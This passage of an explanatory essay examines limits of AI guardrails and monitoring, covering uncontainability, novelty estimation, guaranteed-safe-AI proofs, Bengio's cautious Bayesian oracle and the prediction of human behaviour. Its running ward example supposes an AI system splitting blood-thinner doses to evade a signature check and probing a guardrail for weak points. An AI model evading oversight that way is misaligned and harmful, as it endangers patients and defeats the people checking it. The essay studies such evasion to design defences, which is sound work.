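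An agent can be uncontainable because it is smarter than we are, as in the argument about predicting a chess champion's moves. An agent that is less capable overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this second kind.

An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it uses facts we don't know to form strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to bring cool water from the river, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. A guardrail that reads every proposal can handle ordinary uncontainability but not strong uncontainability, where reading the proposal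 doesn't reveal what it will do.

The main argument that advanced AI will be strongly uncontainable is that past generations could not have understood many of our solutions, and it would be odd if our generation were the first to know all the relevant laws. A second argument is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, because people keep finding new and surprising ways to influence one another.

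Some domains, however, are well understood. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. There is also weak evidence from astronomy that physics doesn't allow anything as powerful as faster-than-light travel, because if it did, we might expect to have seen signs of other civilisations using it.

The historical argument shows that strong uncontainability is possible, but not that a given AI system has reached it. It took whole societies nine centuries to get from the river to the air conditioner, whereas the AI system on the ward may have learned from much the same texts as A. The argument about rich domains seems more relevant to the ward. Pharmacologists understand fairly well how the blood thinner acts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a tired nurse will react to the wording of a note. The hospital could make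 the domain less rich by replacing free-text notes with a fixed set of messages.

A person in the eleventh century could also have avoided every danger from air conditioners by refusing any device they didn't understand. A guardrail can follow the same policy if it can detect actions and concepts it has no description for, though it would also block many good ideas. The policy would fail with the split dose, because two entries of 6 milligrams look familiar.

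### Adding a concept to existing beliefs

Once somebody explains the stickers to A, it has to fit them into its forecasts. Decision theorists call this *growing awareness*. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2024) distinguishes lacking information, such as not knowing whether the nurse used a sticker, from being unaware, such as never having conceived of the stickers. Bayes' rule, the standard way to learn from evidence, deals only with missing information, because it moves probability between events already in the outcome space and cannot add a new one.

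Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for adding events, called *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the events it already knew about stay the same. Suppose A expected the night nurse to give a dose with probability 60 percent, phone the doctor with 30 percent and undo the change in the chart with 10 percent. A then learns about the stickers and gives them 20 percent. The other three become 48, 24 and 8 percent, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The rule doesn't determine what probability A should give the stickers.

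Karni and Vierø allow awareness to grow in two ways, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes as expansion and refinement. In an *expansion*, the set of possible states gets larger, as when A adds the stickers. In a *refinement*, the states stay the same but the agent can describe them in more detail, as A must for the split dose. Suppose A gave two 6-milligram entries a probability of 2 percent. With the new concept, it might divide this into 1.5 percent for two separate doses and 0.5 percent for one dose split to avoid a signature. This changes A's forecast of harm but not its forecast of the entries.

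The paper also points out that an agent's new beliefs usually reflect ordinary learning as well as greater awareness. If A finds out about split doses by seeing one, A learns both that the concept exists and that this AI system splits doses.

For this reason, keeping the old ratios can be a mistake. Schipper says an agent might reasonably give them up when a discovery changes the meaning of events it already knew about, or when an opponent may have caused the discovery. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the second case in an economic setting, where one party can choose what to make the other aware of. If an AI system has been avoiding signatures, A should recheck the small doses that A used to consider routine. Reverse Bayesianism suits the nurse's sticker better, because the nurse wasn't trying to hide anything.

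### Estimating how often something new will happen

Someone who can't describe a new action may still be able to estimate how soon one will turn up. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species that a survey missed. A standard tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *STADS* (2018) reports Good's account that Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma codes.

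The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Suppose the hospital logs 10,000 episodes on the ward and sorts them by type of action. If 30 types occur only once, the chance that the next episode shows a type not in the log is about 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent.

This works because two sums nearly match. An action type with probability *p* has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of not appearing in *n* episodes, so it adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* to the expected probability of seeing something new. Its chance of appearing exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing this by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), which is almost the same as *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* when *p* is small. The sums of these two terms over all types differ by at most 1/*n*.

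A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new types will appear in a further *tn* episodes. As Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, present it, the number is

*t*Φ₁ − *t*²Φ₂ + *t*³Φ₃ − …

where Φₖ is the number of types seen exactly *k* times. If 20 types occurred twice and 10 occurred three times, the forecast for the next 1,000 episodes, with *t* = 0.1, is 3 − 0.2 + 0.01, or about 2.8 new types. The formula can become unstable when *t* is above 1, so the hospital should not use 10,000 episodes to forecast much more than the next 10,000.

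#### How accurate is the estimate?

If the true rate is 0.3 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that the next 1,000 episodes will include between one and six of a new type. But the rate is uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/*n*, whatever the true distribution. With 10,000 episodes, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

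A guarantee with 95 percent confidence is much weaker. A bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places the hospital's true rate within about 5.1 percentage points of the estimate, which allows up to 54 new-type episodes in the next 1,000. The error is usually smaller, because the bound has to hold for the least favourable distribution. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method gives an estimate whose ratio to the true value approaches one for every possible distribution as the sample grows.

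Estimates from small samples are especially sensitive to small changes in the data. Vipulanandan and colleagues give the example of a language model that answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20 percent. If one more or one fewer meaning had occurred only once, the estimate would be 27 or 13 percent. Their proposed correction moves the estimate towards 50 percent when answers with unique meanings make up much of the sample.

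An action that A has seen only once may be nearly as hard to predict as one it has never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. On the ward, the chance that the next episode belongs to a type seen at most once is about (30 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.7 percent.

#### Beliefs about novelty without names

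Schipper connects these statistics to growing awareness. An agent that can't name future discoveries can still consider events such as "the fifth episode shows something new" or "the fifth episode is of the same type as the second". Under a rule from Pitman and Zabell, after *T* episodes of *k* different types, the probability that the next one is new is

(α*k* + θ)/(*T* + θ)

The probability that it is of a particular known type, seen *m* times so far, is (*m* − α)/(*T* + θ). A higher θ makes the agent expect more novelty from the start, and a higher α makes it expect more each time something new turns up.

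Suppose the hospital's log contains 100 types in all. With α = 0.3 and θ = 1, the probability of something new is 31/10,001, close to the Good–Turing estimate. The oldest such rule, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, sets α = 0 and θ = 1. It gives 1/10,001, about thirty times smaller, because the estimate does not depend on how many types have already appeared.

Both rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism and also specify how much probability a new type receives, which reverse Bayesianism alone does not. But an agent can follow either rule consistently and still assign very inaccurate probabilities if its values of α and θ don't suit the ward.

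#### Harm and learning

The hospital can't tell from an estimate of 3 new types per 1,000 episodes whether the next new type will be a sticker or an overdose. But if it has seen no harm so far, it can use that figure to put an upper limit on its estimate of the chance of harm. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has exposed an error so far, the first error will be something new, so the chance that the next test exposes an error is no higher than the chance that it shows something new. Likewise, if none of the 10,000 episodes was harmful, the estimated chance of harm in the next one is at most 0.3 percent. The hospital can get a tighter limit by counting harm directly. With no harm in 10,000 episodes, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.03 percent.

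Both calculations require that somebody has recognised every harm in the log. If reviewers filed split doses under "routine entry", neither calculation would count them. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the reviewers' categories. If they treat each differently worded note as a separate type, almost every type occurs once, and the estimate for notes approaches 100 percent. If they put all chart edits under one heading, no chart edit after the first can count as new.

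The method also assumes that each episode is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, which is false if the target learns. After an update, the AI system might try a new kind of entry every hour because A keeps blocking the familiar ones, but the estimate from the old log would still be 0.3 percent. Conversely, an action nobody had seen on Monday can be routine by Friday if nurses copy the sticker from one another.

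### A predictor that considers every program

Some would reply that a sufficiently general predictor has no missing concepts. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method of prediction that considers every possible program. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* defines the probability this method gives to a string of symbols as the chance that a universal computer, running a program supplied by coin tosses, produces output starting with that string. The coin tosses produce a particular program of *L* bits with probability 2^−*L*, so shorter programs get more weight. If the nurses' use of stickers follows a computable pattern, some program generates it, and Solomonoff's method gave that program a positive weight before the first sticker appeared.

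No computer can run this method exactly, because it would have to know which programs will produce output, and the halting problem rules that out. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a computable method could be simple and nearly as general.

Legg first shows that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. For a predictor of zeros and ones, running it and writing down the opposite of each forecast produces a sequence on which it is wrong every time, much as Dorst's device always turns on the other light. A predictor that gives probabilities does hardly better than guessing if the next symbol is always the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability.

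The program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Legg uses this to derive a limit on simple predictors. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate. If the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, the sequence built to defeat it would also have a program shorter than *n* bits. The predictor would then have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong, which is impossible, so it must be at least about *n* bits long.

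A further theorem shows that, for any consistent formal system of mathematics, there is a limit on *n* beyond which nobody can prove in that system that a particular predictor has this ability, even though such predictors exist. If proofs existed for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could search through all possible proofs and print the first predictor proved to have the ability for some large *n*. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which is a contradiction because predictors with this ability for large *n* have no short description. Legg estimates that the limit is around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and computer, and a program of 1,000 bits is tiny by current standards.

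These results do only limited damage to A, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that if producing the *n*th symbol of a sequence takes fewer than 2^*n* steps, one short predictor can learn it. Nurses and AI systems have limited time to choose each action, so their behaviour probably isn't one of these sequences.

However, Legg's short predictor is useless in practice. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps. With only 100 symbols, this takes about 2^202, or 6 × 10^60, steps. Every description is available, but searching through them takes too much computation, as with the ten-step plans. "Learn" here means only that the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. People may not know when it has reached that point, and one of its mistakes before then could involve a double dose.

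Even Solomonoff's ideal method would not help with the split dose. It forecasts observations, such as the next chart entry, but somebody still has to specify which futures count as harmful. If that specification leaves out avoiding a signature, a perfect forecast of the chart won't add it.

### Fixed or learning?

If the hospital leaves A exactly as it was during the tests, A will keep letting split doses through. If the hospital lets A form new concepts while in use, A may start to catch them, but the tests were done on the earlier version. A new concept could also affect A's forecasts in ordinary cases. A might start blocking any two small doses for the same patient, or become worse at noticing missed doses. Jilk points out that developers must redo a proof whenever they change an agent's code. This applies to predictors as well, and Legg's theorem implies that for very general predictors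 there may be no proof to find.

This problem is more serious if new concepts arrive faster than the hospital can check them. Running a new version of A on the 3,000 stored test cases might take only minutes, but those cases were collected before anyone knew about split doses. They may include few examples or none, so somebody has to collect and label new ones. If the AI system finds a new shortcut every few months, the hospital can probably keep up by releasing A in fixed versions and testing each one, but this won't work if the system finds one every day.

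Keeping the old version in service would make updates safer. The guardrail could block an action whenever either version forecasts too much risk. It would then block everything the old version would have blocked, so the rate of missed harm could not rise in the situations that the old tests covered. But there would be more false alarms. If each version wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions, independently of the others, ten versions together block almost 10 percent. The scheme also assumes that blocking is always safe, which isn't true when a patient urgently needs the dose.

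The hospital could also limit how much a new concept changes old forecasts. Under reverse Bayesianism, if A gives a new outcome probability ε, it multiplies all the old probabilities by 1 − ε, so none of them changes by more than ε. If ε is 0.3 percent, the earlier tests would remain a good guide to the old cases, except for actions very close to the guardrail's limit. This works for an innocent novelty like the sticker. But after split doses are discovered, A's old forecasts ought to change, and the hospital would have to test them again.

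A fixed predictor needs fewer updates if it can flag actions that fit none of its categories and pass them to a person. If it flagged 0.3 percent of ten thousand actions a day, a pharmacist could review the resulting 30. This would catch new kinds of action, but not a dose split across entries that each look familiar. To find those, people would have to examine a random sample of the actions that A allowed, without relying on A's categories.

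Some protections work even if neither A nor its makers ever form the concept. The charting software could add up all the blood thinner entered for a patient in a day and require a signature once the total passes 10 milligrams. The AI system then couldn't avoid the signature by splitting a dose in two, or by dividing it in some other way that nobody has thought of. An over-approximation of the AI system's behaviour works similarly because it includes every combination of entries without describing their purpose.

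## Guarantees that do not require foreseeing every action

If people can prove a limit on the harm a system can do, however it behaves, then safety doesn't require anyone to foresee its actions. For example, a rule that adds up a patient's blood thinner works even if no one can predict how the AI system will divide a dose.

### A robot arm in a cage

Suppose a pharmacy has a robot arm bolted to the floor. The arm has three rigid segments, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres long, so even when it is fully straight, its tip is only 1.2 metres from the base. If the pharmacy builds a fence 1.5 metres from the base on every side, the arm cannot hit anyone outside it. This remains true even if the software has a bug, someone hacks it, or the arm learns a movement that nobody has described.

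The proof relies on an over-approximation. The model allows every combination of joint angles at any speed, which includes everything the real arm can do as well as motions its motors cannot produce. The set of real behaviours, R, is therefore contained in the set the model allows, M (R ⊆ M), so if nothing in M is harmful, nothing in R is harmful.

A new kind of action can still break the proof by making R ⊆ M false. If the arm picks up a wrench 0.4 metres long, its reach grows to 1.6 metres, and it could also throw the wrench over the fence. The engineers have to realise that the arm can throw things, but they don't have to foresee when or why it would. A machine in a cage has few ways to harm someone outside it, and people can hope to list them all.

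### Models that let people do almost anything

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest treating people in a similar way, because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. A *nondeterministic* model avoids this problem by giving each person a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then show that the safety specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

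This works best when equipment limits what people can do. Suppose the ward keeps its blood thinner in a locked cabinet that releases at most one dose per patient in any 12 hours. The hospital could start with a model in which nurses may do anything. The verifier would soon find that a nurse could take out one patient's dose and give it to another. The hospital might then add the assumption that nurses give each dose promptly to the patient named on it. The guarantee against double doses would then depend on nurses doing this, on the lock, and on the cabinet being the only source of the drug, but not on who reads which note or what a green sticker means.

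Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one system can combine rigorous models of its equipment with looser models of the people around it.

The drawback is that an action passes only if it is harmless under every behaviour in M, so adding a behaviour to the model can rule out useful actions but never allow new ones. Suppose the evening nurse gives the eight o'clock dose at eight or not at all. At ten past eight the chart shows no dose, and the AI system proposes moving the dose to ten o'clock. If the model assumes that nurses chart each dose as they give it, the verifier can approve the change. If nurses may chart a dose up to 30 minutes late, the AI system has to wait until half past eight. If they may forget to chart it at all, as real nurses sometimes do, the verifier can never approve the change from the chart alone.

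With the locked cabinet, the verifier can approve such changes again, at least for double doses. But a patient who drops a tablet can't have another until somebody overrides the lock, and the override is a new way to get a double dose.

### Ranges of probability

A nondeterministic model leaves out everything the hospital knows about how often things happen. A set of probabilities includes some of that knowledge without being more precise than the evidence supports, which makes it suitable for Knightian uncertainty.

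Suppose the hospital knows only that nurses leave between 0.1 and 5 percent of doses uncharted, and that when an uncharted dose has been moved to a new time, the night nurse gives a second dose 20 to 60 percent of the time. The risk that moving a dose leads to a second one is then between 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.02 percent and 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 percent must use the upper bound, so it blocks the change. If an audit shows that nurses leave at most 1 percent of doses uncharted, the upper bound falls to 0.6 percent and the guardrail can allow the change.

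The hospital can therefore reduce the cost of caution by learning more, though only about events that the model already includes.

### Is the world too complex to model?

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This is a good answer if people can estimate how unreliable the model is.

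They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world can exist. This is plausible for a deliberate takeover. However, people cannot read or check a model inside a powerful AI system. A verifier also has to cover every plan in advance, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way. The argument does not apply to accidents, since an AI system with a poor model of the ward can still cause a double dose.

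Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. That seems right for guarantees, but many precautions are useful without guaranteeing anything. Having a second nurse check each dose in a hospital will prevent some errors, even if nobody has modeled everything that could go wrong.

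### How small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the reply about uncertainty with a formula. If a system has been proved safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, then the real system has at least a (1 − *ε*)^*n* chance of staying safe for all *n* steps. The next table applies this to 1,000 steps and to a year on a ward with 10,000 actions a day.

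| Chance of error per step | Guarantee for 1,000 steps | Guarantee for a year (3.65 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.000000001 | 99.9999% | 99.6% |

The real system may do better than this, because a model error doesn't always cause harm. But the formula requires that the chance of error at each step stays below *ε* given that no error has occurred so far. If *ε* is only an average for each step taken by itself, the guarantee falls to 1 − *nε*, which is zero for an *ε* of 0.001 and 1,000 steps.

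*ε* is also hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident from tests that it is below one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million steps without an error, or 300 days of normal operation. For one in a billion, it would need more than 800 years. The ward would have to stay the same throughout the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. The result may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

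Errors caused by new concepts are particularly hard to estimate because they come in runs. A model that lacks the concept of splitting doses makes no errors of this kind until the AI system learns to split them, and then the model is wrong every time the AI system does so. The hospital can't predict when that change will happen from a long record without errors, or from Good–Turing estimates, which rely on the assumption that the target isn't learning.

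Over-approximation can replace an unknown error rate with one that engineers can measure. The cabinet's lock fails at a rate that doesn't depend on which shortcuts the AI system has discovered, so the manufacturer can measure that rate by testing thousands of locks. The assumption about the nurses is weaker, because a badly worded note from the AI system could lead one of them to use another patient's dose.

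The hospital could also watch for signs that an assumption has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design for a self-driving car in which monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules. Similarly, the ward could compare the tablets in the cabinet with the chart every hour and stop the AI system from moving doses when they don't match. This would detect an uncharted dose but not a split one, because the tablets still match the chart after a dose is split.

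### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where people have several models of the world and don't know which is correct. If one of them is correct, a guardrail that uses the highest risk predicted by any model can't underestimate the true risk. But a single absurd model could then block everything, so the method ignores models that the data have made implausible.

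It ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. Suppose A is considering four theories of the ward.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of moving the dose |
|---|---|---|
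| Nurses chart every dose at once | 60% | 0.1% |
| Nurses chart some doses late | 30% | 0.5% |
| Night nurses rarely check with evening nurses | 8% | 4% |
| Nurses use signs that aren't in the chart | 2% | 10% |

If α is 0.05, the theory about night nurses stays, because 8/98 is more than 0.05, and the theory about signs drops out, because 2/100 is less. If the guardrail's limit is 1 percent, it blocks the change, because it uses a risk of 4 percent. If it had averaged over all four theories, it would have estimated the risk at 0.73 percent and allowed the change.

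Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the correct theory, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the probability of the correct theory. As data come in, this number never increases on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the correct theory always keeps at least δ times its initial probability, which is more than α, so the method never drops it.

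The theorem holds even if behaviour changes over time, as long as the correct theory describes the changes. For independent data from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted risk. After enough data, that theory's predicted risk is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

High confidence requires a very small α. If the correct theory started with a probability of one in a million and the hospital wants 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.00000005. All four theories in the table would then stay under consideration, along with many stranger ones, and the guardrail would block almost everything.

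#### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine had ten features that were either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features added to the payout. The agent had up to 25 turns to learn about the list by playing. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so the correct one was always among those the guardrails considered.

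Over 10,000 games, guardrails with an α close to zero rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and low winnings. When α was close to 1, they rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories. For 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. This is in the cautious range, where winnings were low even though the game was simple and the list of theories included the true one.

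Even a guardrail that used the correct theory let many machines explode when it allowed up to a 10 percent risk of explosion per action. Taking a 10 percent risk 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

#### When the correct theory is missing

The theorem requires the correct theory to start with a probability above zero. This is the same kind of condition as the grain of truth that lets players learn to predict each other. If no theory on the list includes split doses, more data won't add one. With independent data, the probability moves to the theories that best match the data, which may be wrong about harm. For instance, a theory could predict every chart entry correctly but treat split doses as routine.

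Two theories on the list may also fit the data equally well. Suppose one predicts when harm happens and the other predicts when somebody records harm. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are correct. The cautious method keeps both theories when α is small enough, which is an advantage over choosing one. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

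Bengio and colleagues leave open several practical problems: how to limit overcaution, how to calculate the probabilities quickly enough, and how to make sure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### LawZero's case for an accurate and safe predictor

LawZero wants to approximate this kind of Bayesian reasoning with a neural network. In a 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues argue separately that its predictions would be accurate and that using it would be safe.

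#### Accuracy

The predictor's target is P_n, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from a broad starting belief and a fixed set of *n* observations. Training reduces an error measure that is zero only when the predictor's answers equal P_n. Because each claim in the data is labeled with its source, the predictor should also learn to judge claims instead of only imitating the people who make them.

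If the predictor's answers converge to P_n, unjustified confidence becomes rare. For example, if the predictor assigns a statement a probability above 99.5 percent when P_n assigns it less than 99 percent, the two differ by more than half a percentage point. Gaps this large become rarer as the predictor converges. The paper assumes but does not prove this convergence for the questions that people will ask the predictor in use.

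Accuracy here means agreement with P_n, which can itself be wrong about the world. For P_n to become reliable, a correct causal model must be among those considered, and the data must contain enough information about it. Every future event must also follow a mechanism that already operated in the past. Bengio and colleagues justify this last assumption by saying that causal laws don't change.

This is reasonable for physics but less helpful for habits. Once a nurse invents the sticker, the rule "nurses record doses in the chart" is no longer true, though the laws of physics haven't changed. To predict the sticker, the model would need to rely on something that also stayed the same, such as how busy people find ways to save time.

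#### Safety

The safety argument is about whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that misleads people in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too far above what they would be if it gave no answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Their main theorem is that

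P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, so the argument depends mostly on whether R and C are small.

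R should be small because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it does not directly push the predictor toward dangerous ones.

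The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the tiny number in the example offers little reassurance because the same weights produce all of a neural network's answers. One learned mistake about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause all 10,000 errors. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the errors they need have little effect on training error. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

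#### What the arguments leave out

A reader who doubts that C is small can still rely on the accuracy argument. With enough computation, the predictor approaches P_n, and it is then safe if a guardrail using P_n is good enough. The guardrail's adequacy is a separate assumption, because limiting the risk of each answer doesn't necessarily limit the total risk. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and the effects add up, the probability of that harm rises from, say, one in a million to about 2 percent.

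The guarantee doesn't cover honest errors caused by too little data or computation. It also excludes misuse, questions designed to trick the predictor, agents built on top of it, and interactions between several predictors. The theorems don't settle whether P_n recognises the relevant hazards, which the paper calls "a separate, credible question".

P_n could miss the hazard of the split dose if the data contain nothing about avoiding signatures. Giving no answer also counts as the safe choice in the safety theorem, but it isn't always safe on a ward.

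### What formal proofs can cover

Sceptics doubt that formal proofs will ever cover the threats that worry people most. To prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful, engineers would need a model of how any new virus affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Someone would have to measure those facts, and nobody has measured a whole human body in nearly enough detail.

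Supporters of formal proof reply that engineers can prove simpler properties. For example, they could prove that the synthesiser refuses any sequence without a digital signature from a biosafety committee, which doesn't require a model of viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other properties of this kind, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that AI hardware can be switched off remotely.

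This is a good reply, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the committee. The same is true on the ward, where developers could prove that the charting software never accepts more than 10 milligrams of blood thinner a day for a patient unless the pharmacist signs the request. But they could not prove that the pharmacist will notice a dangerous request before signing it, or that no note will ever confuse a nurse.

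A proof about a machine can also fail because of lower-level details that it leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly accessing certain cells can change the data in neighbouring ones, which a proof about the software would assume to be impossible. A buyer also needs to know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes. One proposal is to add sensors that erase the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it. Sceptics expect buyers would still need regular physical inspections.

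Better theory can make engineered structures much safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4 percent per decade. But unlike wind and traffic on a bridge, an AI system that gains from getting past a guardrail might search for its weakest part, so rules that have worked for well-meaning engineers may not be enough.

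Supporters also hope that AI will do much of the work. AI systems can now write computer-checkable proofs of very hard theorems, so writing the proof is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. The hospital would still need a model of the ward that includes everything important, and a proof checker can't detect omissions.

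## Experiments on predicting people

The hospital's model of the ward would have to predict what the nurses do. Researchers have tested how well black-box models can forecast people, mostly using survey answers and laboratory choices. In a fair test, they *hold out* some data, meaning they keep it from the model until they have its forecasts, and compare the model's score with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. The difficulty of the test depends on which data they hold out, because forecasting new people in a familiar experiment is easier than forecasting behaviour in a new one.

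### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a 2017 contest in which 160 teams of researchers competed to predict how the lives of American families would turn out. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9.

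For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had joined job training. The organisers withheld the other half's outcomes to score the forecasts.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

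R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for always guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than when guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is about 2.5 percent smaller.

The organisers also built a simple regression model from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this model, and many did worse. The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly helped. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were largest for the families where the event happened.

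That last finding is a reason for caution about guardrails, because harm on the ward is also rare. But in the contest, six years separated the data from the outcomes, whereas A uses data from just before an action takes effect. Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary with the outcome, the data and the time between them.

### Centaur

Psychology experiments test prediction at much shorter range. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on this dataset, called Psych-101, to predict each choice from the text before it, and named the resulting model Centaur.

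Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and held out the rest. They compared it with Llama without the extra training, and with specialised models that psychologists use for particular experiments. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. They then tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

The next table converts their scores into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person really made. (It is a geometric mean, e^−*L*, where *L* is the average negative log-likelihood.)

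| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Changed task structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The rows can't be compared because some tasks have more possible answers than others. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a game from Centaur's training data, Psych-101. The changed task was a gambling game with three options. It was close to the training data, which included similar games with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out all experiments on it. Centaur still predicted people better than Llama in every case.

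In a study using economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses correctly 64 percent of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matching statistics only 35 percent of the time. Binz and colleagues regard this as a sign that Centaur resembles people, who showed the same weakness in the original study. The weakness would be a defect in a guardrail that has to predict both people and AI systems.

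### Does Centaur rely on shortcuts?

People often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model can predict their choices fairly well without any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from such patterns. Centaur beat those models even when the text contained no psychological task, and on other tasks it did worse than them when its input left out the earlier choices.

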